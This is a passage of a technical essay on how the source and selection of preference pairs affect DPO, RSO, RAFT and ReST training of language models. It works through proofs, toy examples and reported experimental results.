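Liu and colleagues nearly make this objection themselves. Before comparing sources of pairs, they remark that the preference equation does not depend on the distribution of y₁ and y₂, so one has to decide how to obtain them. Yet they write in the abstract that the estimator "requires labeled preference pairs sampled from that policy", while in the body they call such samples desirable.

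The argument would also count against RSO. Its reward model is trained on human comparisons of responses from other policies, and that model is RSO's only source of information about human preferences. If fitting a likelihood to such pairs were invalid, the reward model would have the same problem, and drawing new responses from π_r would not fix it.

### Why the source of the pairs drops out

A short proof shows when DPO reaches the same policy from any source. Let w be the share of comparisons that involve a particular pair, p the true probability that the first response wins, and q_θ the probability that the policy's implicit rewards predict. With unlimited data the DPO loss is

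L(θ) = Σ w · [ H(p) + KL(p‖q_θ) ],

where the sum runs over pairs, H(p) is the entropy of the label, and the KL divergence compares two yes-or-no distributions. Pukdee and colleagues prove this decomposition for Bradley–Terry training in general, and Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, derive it for DPO.

The entropy does not depend on the policy. Each KL term is at least zero, and is zero only when q_θ = p. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, π* predicts p correctly for every pair, so every KL term is zero under π*. Changing the weights therefore cannot make any other policy better than π*.

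Any minimiser must match p on every pair in the data, so it has the same log-ratio gaps as π* on those pairs. If the comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through a chain, these gaps determine the whole policy, so π* is the only minimiser.

In the earlier example, we can set β = 1 and sample both responses in each pair from the supervised model. After we discard pairs of identical responses, A–B pairs make up 47% of the comparisons and C–D pairs 2%. If we sample from π* instead, the shares are 9% and 26%. A sufficiently flexible policy trained on unlimited labels converges to π* on either dataset.

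Agarwal and colleagues reach the same conclusion for other losses, provided that a single policy in the class minimises the expected loss on every pair. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, add the converse for DPO that if preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, some samplers that cover all responses lead to different optima. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists independence from the source of samples as an advantage of DPO, but notes that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee any particular increase in expected reward.

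The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class that contains π*, comparisons that connect the responses, and unlimited data. It also assumes that the label depends only on the two responses, not on where they came from. Real training violates all of these assumptions to some extent.

### Responses missing from the data

The DPO loss evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a policy minimises the loss, so does any policy that multiplies the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor and distributes the remaining probability over other responses in any way. For example, if the data compare A, B and C but never include D, training fixes the ratios among A, B and C, but D can have any probability between zero and one.

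In practice, the network fills some of this gap because it tends to treat similar texts alike. Kim and colleagues found that one training step on a single pair made both the chosen response and a response similar in meaning more likely. When they took a step on a whole dataset, these side effects interfered, and many chosen responses became less likely. Generalisation therefore gives unseen responses some probability, but the loss cannot measure whether that probability is right.

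*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model. Coverage is *global* if no policy in the class makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference model does. *Local* coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

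Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference model produces only y₁ and y₂. Suppose β = 1 and DPO has learned implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ that are each too low by 0.01. Their probabilities then sum to e^(−0.01), or about 0.99, and the remaining 1% goes to y₃. Since the reference model never produces y₃, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity, even though the error on the training responses is small.

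Reinforcement learning avoids this outcome because it measures the KL penalty on responses that the current policy generates. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β, but DPO's implicit reward has no such bound.

This worst-case result shows that some policy with nearly perfect implicit rewards on the data performs badly, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO might never output that policy. A language model also gives every finite string nonzero probability, so the penalty would be very large rather than infinite. The distinction still matters for text, where the global constant C can be enormous.

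Song and colleagues' remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the existing pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh responses by the policy in training. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO, with KL divergences from the reference model of 49 and 69 nats. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 46.4% and 42.2%. Reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, still had higher win rates. HyPO's new samples bear on Liu and colleagues' claim because nobody labels them. They improve training because the penalty is estimated on responses the policy is likely to produce, so the improvement does not depend on preference pairs from π*.

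Drawing pairs from π* would not widen coverage in principle, because its formula gives a response positive probability exactly when the supervised model does. A finite sample from π* would cover good responses more and bad ones less. At β = 0.25, π* gives D 95% of the time and A less than 0.01% of the time, so only about one pair in 8,600 would include A. The training data would therefore contain almost no evidence about whether to stop giving A, which the supervised model gives half the time.

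### When the policy class does not contain π*

The proof assumes a policy that can match every preference probability at once. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so in general it cannot match them all. Reducing one KL term can then increase another, and the weights on the terms determine which errors the policy makes.

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The supervised model has θ = 0, so it samples the responses uniformly, with an average reward of 2. A positive θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and a negative θ does the opposite.

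The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. Each kind of pair pulls θ towards its own target:

- The first response should lead the third by 1, which requires βθ = 1.
- The second should lead the third by 2, which requires βθ = −2.
- The second should lead the first by 1, which requires βθ = −0.5.

A negative θ favours the best response and fits two of the three comparisons. But if comparisons of the first and third responses greatly outnumber the others, θ ends up positive. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero shows that, when the other two comparisons are equally common, this happens once first–third comparisons are more than 3.65 times as common as either.

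The table shows the result at β = 1 for several mixtures of pairs, with unlimited and correct Bradley–Terry labels. The objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty.

| Training pairs | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% first–third, 5% each of the others | 0.60 | 54%, 16%, 30% | 1.87 | 1.76 |
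| All three equally common | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Drawn from π* | −0.55 | 17%, 52%, 30% | 2.22 | 2.13 |
| Best possible θ | −1.00 | 9%, 66%, 25% | 2.42 | 2.15 |

With the uneven mixture, DPO makes the second-best response the most probable, halves the probability of the best one, and lowers the average reward below its level before training. More data, better labels or a better optimiser would not help, because the policy already minimises the loss exactly. The supervised model gives every response a probability of one third, so global coverage holds with C = 3 and missing responses are not the cause either. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO under global coverage also assumes accurate implicit rewards, which no value of θ provides here.

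Pairs from π* do well in this example, but that doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' recommendation, because they can do badly when the rewards are different. Suppose the second and third responses exchange rewards, so that the rewards are 2, 1 and 3, and β is 0.5. Then π* mostly generates the third response and sometimes the first, and 87% of its pairs compare those two. The third usually wins, so training pushes down the probability of the first. It can do this only by lowering θ, which makes the second response, the worst of the three, more likely. DPO on these pairs gives the worst response a probability of 71% and reduces the average reward from 2 to 1.51, whereas pairs from the supervised model would have raised it to 2.15.

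Pairs sampled from the policy being trained suit a restricted policy class, as we can see from the squared loss used in reward-model distillation, which matches βΔ to the difference between two rewards. If both responses come from that policy and we hold the pairs fixed while differentiating, the gradient of the loss is −4β times the gradient of the original objective J. A downhill step on the loss is therefore an uphill step on J, even if no setting of the parameters reaches π*. This argument supports sampling pairs from the current policy rather than from π*, and the two can be far apart when the class is restricted.

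### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' own remedy, AuxDPO, leaves the pairs alone and changes the loss. It adds a trainable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, so that the offsets can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Without a constraint, the offsets could fit the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

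Σ_y π_sft(y|x) · δ(x,y) · ∇log π_sft(y|x) = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the model's weights, and the constraint sums over prompts as well. Offsets that satisfy this condition do not change the direction in which reinforcement learning would first move the supervised model.

For the three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, the constraint requires the first two offsets to be equal. If both are 1.5 and the third is zero, the first response leads the third by 1 when βθ + 1.5 = 1, and the second leads the third by 2 when −βθ + 1.5 = 2. Both equations give βθ = −0.5, which also makes the gap between the first two correct. Every pair now fits, so the pair counts no longer affect θ, which is correctly negative. The result agrees with the best possible θ only when β is large and the policy stays near its starting point. At β = 1, AuxDPO would reach θ = −0.5, while the best value is about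 −1.

In practice, Gopalan and colleagues add two offsets per training pair and enforce the constraint with a penalty on each batch. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. The original model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. When training and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They also measured how often three models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data.

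These gains are large, but they are not direct evidence that AuxDPO corrects for uneven pair counts, because the experiments compare losses on given datasets without varying how often each kind of pair appears. The per-example offsets could also help by compensating for mislabelled pairs. The runs in which Gopalan and colleagues froze most of the network are better evidence for their explanation. AuxDPO did much better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which is when a limited policy class should do the most harm.

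### Preferences that fit no single reward

A larger network can reduce the previous problem, but it cannot help when the preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues measure this violation with the *triangle-curl*. The curl of three responses is the sum of the preference log-odds around the cycle (first over second, second over third, third over first). The triangle-curl is the average squared curl over triples drawn independently from the same source as the pairs. It is zero exactly when a reward function fits the preferences.

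Preferences can have positive triangle-curl without being cyclic. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, the ordering is consistent. But each win rate has log-odds of about 1, so the curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A reward model that matched the first two win rates would predict that A beats C 88% of the time.

For a cycle in which each response beats the next 73% of the time, the curl is 3 for three different responses and zero if any two are the same. Three independent uniform draws are all different with probability 2/9, so the triangle-curl is 3² × 2/9 = 2. Wills and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible network can reduce the excess loss to at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, which is 0.083 here. The actual minimum is 0.074 per pair drawn. Their bound for finite datasets adds terms for the size of the network and the number of comparisons. More comparisons reduce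 the sampling error but don't change the triangle-curl term.

The source of the pairs now affects which response DPO prefers. In the cycle, suppose A and B each make up 45% of the responses and C makes up 10%. Most comparisons are then between A and B, which A tends to win. The DPO minimiser gives implicit rewards of about 0.33 to A, 0 to C and −0.33 to B. If B and C are the common responses instead, B comes first and C last, even though people's preferences are the same.

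Sampling from π* cannot settle this, since no true reward exists to define π*. RSO's estimate has a related difficulty, because Liu and colleagues draw the baseline response for their reward scores at random from the supervised model. In the cycle, C scores highest when the baseline is A, but A scores highest when it is B, so the ranking of responses under π_r depends on a random draw.

### When the source decides the label

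Developers sometimes build pairs without asking anyone to compare the responses, for example by taking one response from a strong model and one from a weak model and labelling the strong model's response as chosen. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the chosen response comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one independently from p₋, the labels fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with reward log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)]. The source of the responses therefore matters in this design, because it defines the reward.

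Sampling from π* would be essential if the chosen responses came from π* and the rejected ones from the supervised model. The reward is then log(π*/π_sft), and with γ = 1 the DPO loss has its minimum at π*. In the four-response example, a pair in which D is chosen over C has probability 0.293 × 0.15, and the opposite pair has probability 0.323 × 0.05. The odds are 2.72, or e, which matches the reward difference of 1 between D and C at β = 1. No labels are needed, because the difference between the two sources carries all the information. RSO instead draws both responses from π_r and uses a reward model to judge which is better.

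The result depends on the two responses being independent. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may fit poorly if developers write the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

### What the source changes when data are limited

Even when all the other conditions hold, an estimate from a finite set of noisy labels has some error, and its size depends on which pairs people compared. For the four-response example at β = 1, the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression gives the errors after 1,000 human comparisons. The true reward gap is 1 in both cases shown, and the shortfall is the expected loss on the objective J.

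| Source of pairs | Standard error, gap between A and B | Standard error, gap between C and D | Expected shortfall on J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.010 |
| Optimal policy | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| All six pairs equally often | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.004 |

Sampling pairs from π* gives a more precise estimate of the gap between the two best responses and a less precise estimate of the gap between the two worst. This trade-off is worthwhile because the trained policy will mostly choose among good responses, and it reduces the shortfall by more than half. But comparing all six pairs equally often works just as well, so π* is not the only good source. Equal comparison isn't possible for real text, because almost every possible string is gibberish and a sampler has to favour plausible responses somehow.

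Agarwal and colleagues' error bound gives a more general version of this advantage. The bound includes a constant C that limits how much larger the policy's squared error can be on responses from the ideal policy than on responses in the data. If the data come from the ideal policy, C can be 1. If they come from the supervised model, C may have to be as large as the largest ratio of π* to π_sft, which is 5.9 in the four-response example.

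Pukdee and colleagues find that two properties of the data determine how accurately a model ranks responses. One is the size of the reward gaps, since a small error cannot reverse a large gap. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs constrain the differences that matter at test time. In a simulation with sixteen items, they varied the rejected responses from very poor to very good. Both extremes had low connectivity and led to poor accuracy. With real data, they trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82% accuracy, SHP gave 78%, and two safety-focused datasets gave 74% and 75%. SHP had the smallest reward gaps of the four but at least four times the connectivity of either safety dataset, so a close match to the test distribution seems to have made up for its small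 gaps.

The benefit of better responses may also depend on how far training has progressed. Kim and colleagues study a simple model in which the policy draws a number from a normal distribution and the reward falls with the number's squared distance from a target. They compare ordinary pairs with pairs in which one response is the best of K candidates. When the policy's mean is three standard deviations from the target and K is large, the best-of-K pairs carry about five times as much information about the parameters. When the mean is near the target, they carry at most three quarters as much, because the best candidates then lie close to the mean and give little information about where it should move.

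Their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model found modest gains. They replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the supervised model's best candidates, as scored by a reward model. The resulting policy beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. After a further round with candidates from the new policy, the win rate against ordinary DPO rose to 58.6%, though that round also involved more training and a new starting point. This is consistent with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most.

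Liu and colleagues' claim holds only as a practical reason to draw pairs near π*. Doing so concentrates a limited number of labels on the responses that a good policy would choose between. This can save data and steer a limited policy class towards errors that matter less, but the example with rewards 2, 1 and 3 shows that it can also make a policy from such a class worse than the supervised model. The argument is weaker still for RSO, because the same reward model selects and labels the responses. If that model overrates a response, RSO will draw it too often and then tend to mark it as the winner.

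## Choosing where the training responses come from

The easiest option is to train on existing human comparisons, which Liu and colleagues call "direct". A developer with a reward model can also generate pairs of responses from the supervised model and use the reward model to pick the winners ("sft-sample-rank"). RSO does the same with responses drawn approximately from the estimated optimal policy π_r ("rso-sample-rank"). Two other methods imitate good responses instead of using pairs. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes the model on the best of several responses to each prompt. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes it on every response whose reward exceeds a threshold.

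### Existing human comparisons

Direct training needs no new responses or labels. For summarisation, Liu and colleagues had 93,000 human choices between Reddit post summaries written by several different models. The drawback is that the model being trained might never write summaries like these.

Zhao and colleagues seem to have run into this problem with SLiC. When they trained on human pairs, the loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer. Training on the model's own ranked samples converged. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar summaries in the human data caused the difference. They still got a usable model from the human pairs by using a ranking model to choose the checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint's summaries averaged 41 words, compared with 38 after training on the model's own samples and 24 for the supervised model. Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints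 the same way, so in both experiments "direct" training relied on a reward model to decide when to stop.

### From comparisons to a score

The other options need a reward model from the start. Zhao and colleagues compared two designs, both built on an 11-billion-parameter language model. The pointwise model takes one response and outputs "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" is the response's score. The pairwise model takes two responses and outputs "A" or "B". On held-out human comparisons of summaries, the pointwise model matched the human choice 71.34% of the time and the pairwise model 73.23%.

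Part of the difference may come from the labels. A mediocre summary is labelled "Good" if it was paired with a bad one, and the pointwise model is not given the other summary. The usual Bradley–Terry training avoids this problem because it scores each response separately but computes the loss from the difference between the two scores.

Liu and colleagues adopted the pairwise design and randomly swapped the order of the two responses in training so that the model would not learn to favour a position. The model reached the same 73.23% on summaries and 69.75% on assistant dialogues.

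A pairwise model can label pairs immediately, but weighting by reward requires a score for each response. Liu and colleagues use the log-odds that the response beats their randomly drawn baseline. If ρ is the model's probability that it does, the score is the logit of ρ:

r(x,y) = log[ρ/(1 − ρ)].

The conversion is sensitive to small errors in the win probability when a response is much better than the baseline. Win probabilities of 99% and 99.5% become scores of 4.6 and 5.3. At β = 0.5, the value Liu and colleagues usually used, this difference gives the second response four times the weight of the first. An error of this size doesn't affect validation accuracy, because both probabilities predict the correct winner.

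### Four ways of weighting the same samples

If a developer generates many responses from the supervised model and scores them all, the methods other than direct training differ in how much weight they give each response. Training on pairs sampled from the supervised model gives every response equal weight. RSO weights responses by exp(r/β), in practice by accepting each candidate with a probability that depends on its reward. RAFT keeps only the top response in each batch, and ReST keeps every response that scores above a threshold.

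The table shows the resulting distributions in the four-response example, where A to D have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. RSO uses β = 1, RAFT takes the best of eight, and ReST keeps responses with a reward of at least 2.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised pairs (equal weights) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 |
| RSO (exponential) | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
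| RAFT (top one) | 0.004 | 0.164 | 0.496 | 0.337 | 2.16 | 1.12 |
| ReST (threshold) | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 2.25 | 1.61 |

RAFT and ReST reach higher rewards here, but move further from the supervised model. On the original objective with β = 1, RAFT's distribution scores 1.05 and ReST's 0.64, compared with 1.23 for RSO's and 0.75 for the supervised model itself. A smaller β would penalise the extra movement less.

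Responses that pass the threshold keep their relative frequencies from the supervised model, so C remains three times as common as D. RAFT uses only the order of the rewards. If D's reward were 30 instead of 3, RAFT's row would stay the same, while RSO would draw D almost every time. Dong and colleagues consider this insensitivity to the reward's scale an advantage, and it is one if the reward model ranks well but exaggerates differences.

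For RAFT and ReST, the distribution described by the row in the table is also the training target. Both usually minimise cross-entropy, the ordinary supervised loss, which is lowest when the policy reproduces the distribution of its training responses. For the two pair-based methods, the row describes only which responses are compared. Under the conditions given earlier, DPO reaches the same policy from either row.

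The maximum-likelihood argument for RSO is therefore correct for imitation, although it fails for pairs. A model fine-tuned on samples from π_r converges to π_r, and it needs samples from that distribution to do so. RSO could in principle skip the pairs and fine-tune the model on its accepted responses. But pairs also train the model on what to avoid, which may help considerably in practice. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the best of eight samples performed much worse than SLiC on the same kind of samples.

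### RAFT and ReST in use

Dong and colleagues applied RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning) to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using Anthropic's assistant dialogues. In each round they generated K responses to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the one with the highest reward for each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on the 2,048 selected responses. The next round sampled from the updated model. With K = 32, the average reward on held-out prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29.

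A larger K gives better training targets, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If rewards are bounded, the expected reward of the best of K responses exceeds the average by at most a constant times √(log K). In one set of runs, raising K from 8 to 32 increased the final reward from 2.18 to 2.33. A higher decoding temperature made the trained model's text more varied but slightly reduced its reward. Dong and colleagues suggest using the highest temperature at which the samples still look sensible and making up for the lost reward with a larger K.

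The samples can come from a model other than the one being trained. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B, which started with an average reward of −1.23. Training on its own best responses raised the average to 0.21, while training on the best responses of the larger LLaMA model raised it to 0.74. A stronger model can therefore supply responses that a weaker one would rarely produce.

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation. A Grow step generates translations from the current model, scores them and adds them to the original training data. Several Improve steps then fine-tune the model on the examples in this dataset whose reward is above a threshold. The threshold rises at each step, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 for rewards between 0 and 1. Because the Improve steps reuse the same dataset, the model has to generate translations less often. On German-to-English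 translation, four Improve steps raised the average reward from 71.9 to 77.8 on a scale of 100.

Raising the threshold leaves less data, and language models quickly overfit small datasets, so Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate at each step. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model, which suggests that some of the measured improvement came from overfitting to the reward model.

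A fixed threshold also assumes that rewards are comparable between prompts. Human comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so a reward of 0.8 may be excellent for one prompt and ordinary for another. The threshold can therefore remove every response to a prompt with low scores while keeping even poor responses to a prompt with high scores. Gulcehre and colleagues had less of this problem in translation because they used a metric that experts had designed to rate each translation on its own. RAFT avoids the problem by ranking the responses to each prompt separately.

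Thresholds suit tasks with checkable answers even better. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST for mathematics and programming by using a binary reward, so the filter keeps correct solutions in the proportions the model produced them. Exponential weighting gives the same distribution as β approaches zero, because the weight of a wrong answer becomes negligible and all correct answers have equal weight. *ReST-RL* (2025) keeps the filter but relies less on imitation. It selects promising openings of responses, and the model writes new endings for them during reinforcement learning.

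Many developers call fine-tuning on the top responses "rejection sampling", though it usually lacks the random acceptance step of the statistical method. Manning's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* describes this kind of fine-tuning as very widely used in preference training but poorly documented, with no standard implementation.

### What sampling and scoring cost

For RSO, Liu and colleagues generated 64 candidate responses per prompt and kept 8. One candidate serves as the baseline, so scoring the others against it takes 63 reward-model calls, and labelling the pairs takes 4 more. RAFT and ReST also need 63 calls for 64 candidates. Sampling pairs from the supervised model can be done with 8 responses and at most 7 calls, and direct training needs no generated responses or reward-model calls.

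RSO generates eight times as much text as the plain method, but Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time. The supervised model does not change during sampling, so many machines can process the prompts in parallel, and they need to process each prompt only once, however many times training passes over the data. The reward model is also fast because it outputs a single token.

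Reinforcement learning with PPO has to generate new responses after every update and keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, a reference copy, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. Zhao and colleagues cut the memory for model weights to about a quarter of PPO's by scoring the responses in advance. These comparisons date from 2023 and used small models with short outputs. Generating 64 long reasoning traces per prompt would use a much larger share of the compute budget.

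### Turning responses into pairs

Eight responses can form 28 pairs. The simplest scheme matches them at random once, which gives four pairs. A knockout tournament then compares the winners with each other until one response remains, which gives seven pairs in total because each comparison eliminates one response.

A tournament also gives more weight to responses with higher rewards, because they stay in longer. In a tournament of eight, the winner appears in three pairs and a first-round loser in one. In the four-response example, the average reward of the responses in the pairs rises from 0.75 with a single round to 1.02 with a tournament of 8 and 1.17 with a tournament of 64. Drawing from the optimal policy at β = 1 gives an average of 1.76.

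Liu and colleagues tested six combinations on Reddit summaries, using the DPO loss and a 770-million-parameter policy. The table gives the share of summaries that beat the human-written reference, first as judged by the reward model that labelled the pairs and then as judged by PaLM 2-L, a larger language model.

| Responses per prompt | Pairing | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
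| 8 from the supervised model | one round | 88.63% | 68.51% |
| 8 from the supervised model | tournament | 90.69% | 68.57% |
| 64 from the supervised model | one round | 88.91% | 68.84% |
| 64 from the supervised model | tournament | 91.14% | 71.08% |
| 8 weighted by reward, from 64 | one round | 92.37% | 71.86% |
| 8 weighted by reward, from 64 | tournament | 93.35% | 71.69% |

Eight reward-weighted responses, paired once, scored 0.78 points higher with the judge than all 64 supervised responses in a tournament. This difference is too small to mean much, because the judge's figures seem to vary by about half a point. Liu and colleagues report 68.51% for eight supervised samples in this comparison but 69.02% in their main results, with an identical reward-model score.

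The table therefore offers little support for exponential weights in particular. The two methods that did best both start with 64 candidates and concentrate the comparisons on good ones. Neither generating 64 candidates without concentrating on the best nor running a tournament among only eight helped much. RSO's clearer advantage is that it trains on 4 pairs per prompt, while the large tournament uses 63.

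The win rate measured by the reward model also rose with every tournament, even when the judge's evaluations showed no improvement. Zhao and colleagues used only their ranking model to evaluate SLiC when they increased the number of candidates from 8 to 64. The win rate rose from 86.21% to 86.41%, and they concluded that more candidates do not help much. Liu and colleagues' evidence suggests that a ranking model might have missed a real improvement.

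Recent pipelines often use a simpler rule. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt from the supervised model, scoring them with a 120-billion-parameter judge model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The developers discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning that longer responses are better. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also describes scoring the model's own samples with an in-house reward model for writing tasks, but people constructed and labelled the pairs for instruction-following. The developers built more than 100,000 pairs in total.

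Pairing the best response with the worst makes labelling errors less likely, which is useful when reward models disagree with people on more than a quarter of pairs. But it rarely compares two good responses. In the running example, the two best responses, C and D, make up 1.5% of random pairs from the supervised model, but only 0.1% of pairs made from the best and worst of four samples. A policy trained on best-and-worst pairs learns to avoid A but gets almost no direct evidence about whether to prefer C or D.

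Other rules select pairs by reward without always taking the extremes. *CRPO* (2025) describes RS-DPO, which keeps any pair whose reward gap exceeds a threshold. *Ada-RS* (2026) accepts each candidate pair with a probability computed from the rewards.

### The quality of chosen and rejected responses

Pan and colleagues derive a formula for how the two sides of the pairs shape the trained policy. Let π_chosen and π_rejected be the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses. If the two responses in a pair are independent, the DPO loss has its minimum at

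π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_sft(y|x) · [π_chosen(y|x)/π_rejected(y|x)]^(1/β).

This is the optimal-policy formula with log(π_chosen/π_rejected) as the reward, the same reward as when responses are labelled by their source. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the supervised model, the policy becomes π_chosen. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can be. The rejected distribution may matter little, since changing it where π_chosen is already small hardly affects the policy.

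The independence assumption fails when someone picks the better of two responses, because whether a response is chosen then depends on its opponent. For pairs from the supervised model in the running example, the ratio π_chosen/π_rejected is each response's odds of beating a random opponent: 0.54, 1.28, 2.97 and 7.01 for A to D. At β = 1, the formula gives D a probability of 24% and A 19%. The optimal policy, which is the true minimum of the DPO loss, gives D 29% and A 15%. The formula gets the order right but understates the reward differences because it discards which response beat which.

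The formula is less accurate for best-against-worst pairs labelled by a consistent judge. It gives a finite policy, but the actual loss keeps falling as the gaps widen.

Their experiments are more informative about such data. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts from two public datasets. For each prompt, they took five responses from various sources and ranked them with a reward model. They then varied one response in the preference pair while keeping the other fixed. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's, corrected for length. The supervised model scored 12.7.

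| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points on UltraFeedback and 5.7 on Open Assistant 2. Replacing a high-quality rejected response with the worst one added 2.9 and 1.3 points, respectively. Changing the rejected response therefore had a smaller effect, though on UltraFeedback each drop in its quality helped.

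In the first four rows, the gap between the two responses widens as the chosen one improves, so either change could explain the gain. Pan and colleagues used further datasets to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with identical chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. This is good evidence that selecting extreme pairs helps mainly because the chosen responses are better.

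Pan and colleagues prove that DPO is nearly equivalent to imitating the chosen responses when those responses are fixed, the rejected ones come from the current policy and β is small. Every pair then has nearly the same weight in the gradient, and the gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples. The rejected responses therefore contribute little beyond a weak KL penalty. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6 and ordinary fine-tuning on the same chosen responses scored 35.8.

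Zhao and colleagues found a much larger advantage for comparisons over imitation than Pan and colleagues did, probably because the good responses came from different sources. In Pan and colleagues' data, many came from other models and were better than what the supervised model usually writes, so imitating them was valuable. Zhao and colleagues' model could imitate only the best of its own eight attempts.

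The source of the rejected responses may matter more than their quality. When Pan and colleagues used the model's own responses as 10% of the rejected ones, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with the highest-quality chosen responses, and from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. In the first case, however, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. On Open Assistant 2 prompts, every pairing in the table also made the model worse at following precise instructions than it was before preference training.

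### Spending a limited number of human labels

A developer can generate many more responses than human annotators can compare. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) work out which pairs to send to the annotators. They choose all the pairs before collecting any labels because companies often commission annotation in large batches.

They prove that, with n labels and a sufficiently well-behaved policy class, DPO's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is at most a constant times

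(1/n) · trace(I · Σ⁻¹).

The matrix Σ measures how much information the selected comparisons give about each direction in which the model's parameters can move. The Fisher information matrix I measures how much the policy's output changes in each direction. The trace is large if the comparisons give little information about a direction that strongly affects the output. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for any method of learning from the labels, so a better training algorithm cannot make up for a poor choice of pairs.

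If the policy has a separate parameter for each response, the trace is proportional to the average uncertainty that remains, after the selected comparisons, about the reward gap between two responses drawn from the optimal policy. In the four-response example at β = 1, the trace is 2.05 for pairs from the supervised model and 1.10 both for pairs from the optimal policy and for all six pairs used equally often. This is the same ranking as before.

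The matrices depend on the optimal policy, which nobody knows before collecting the labels. Han and colleagues substitute the supervised model and show that the resulting choice is nearly optimal if the two policies are close. For language models, they further approximate by representing each response as the network's internal state after the response's last token. They then use an optimiser to assign a weight to every candidate pair, and sample pairs according to these weights.

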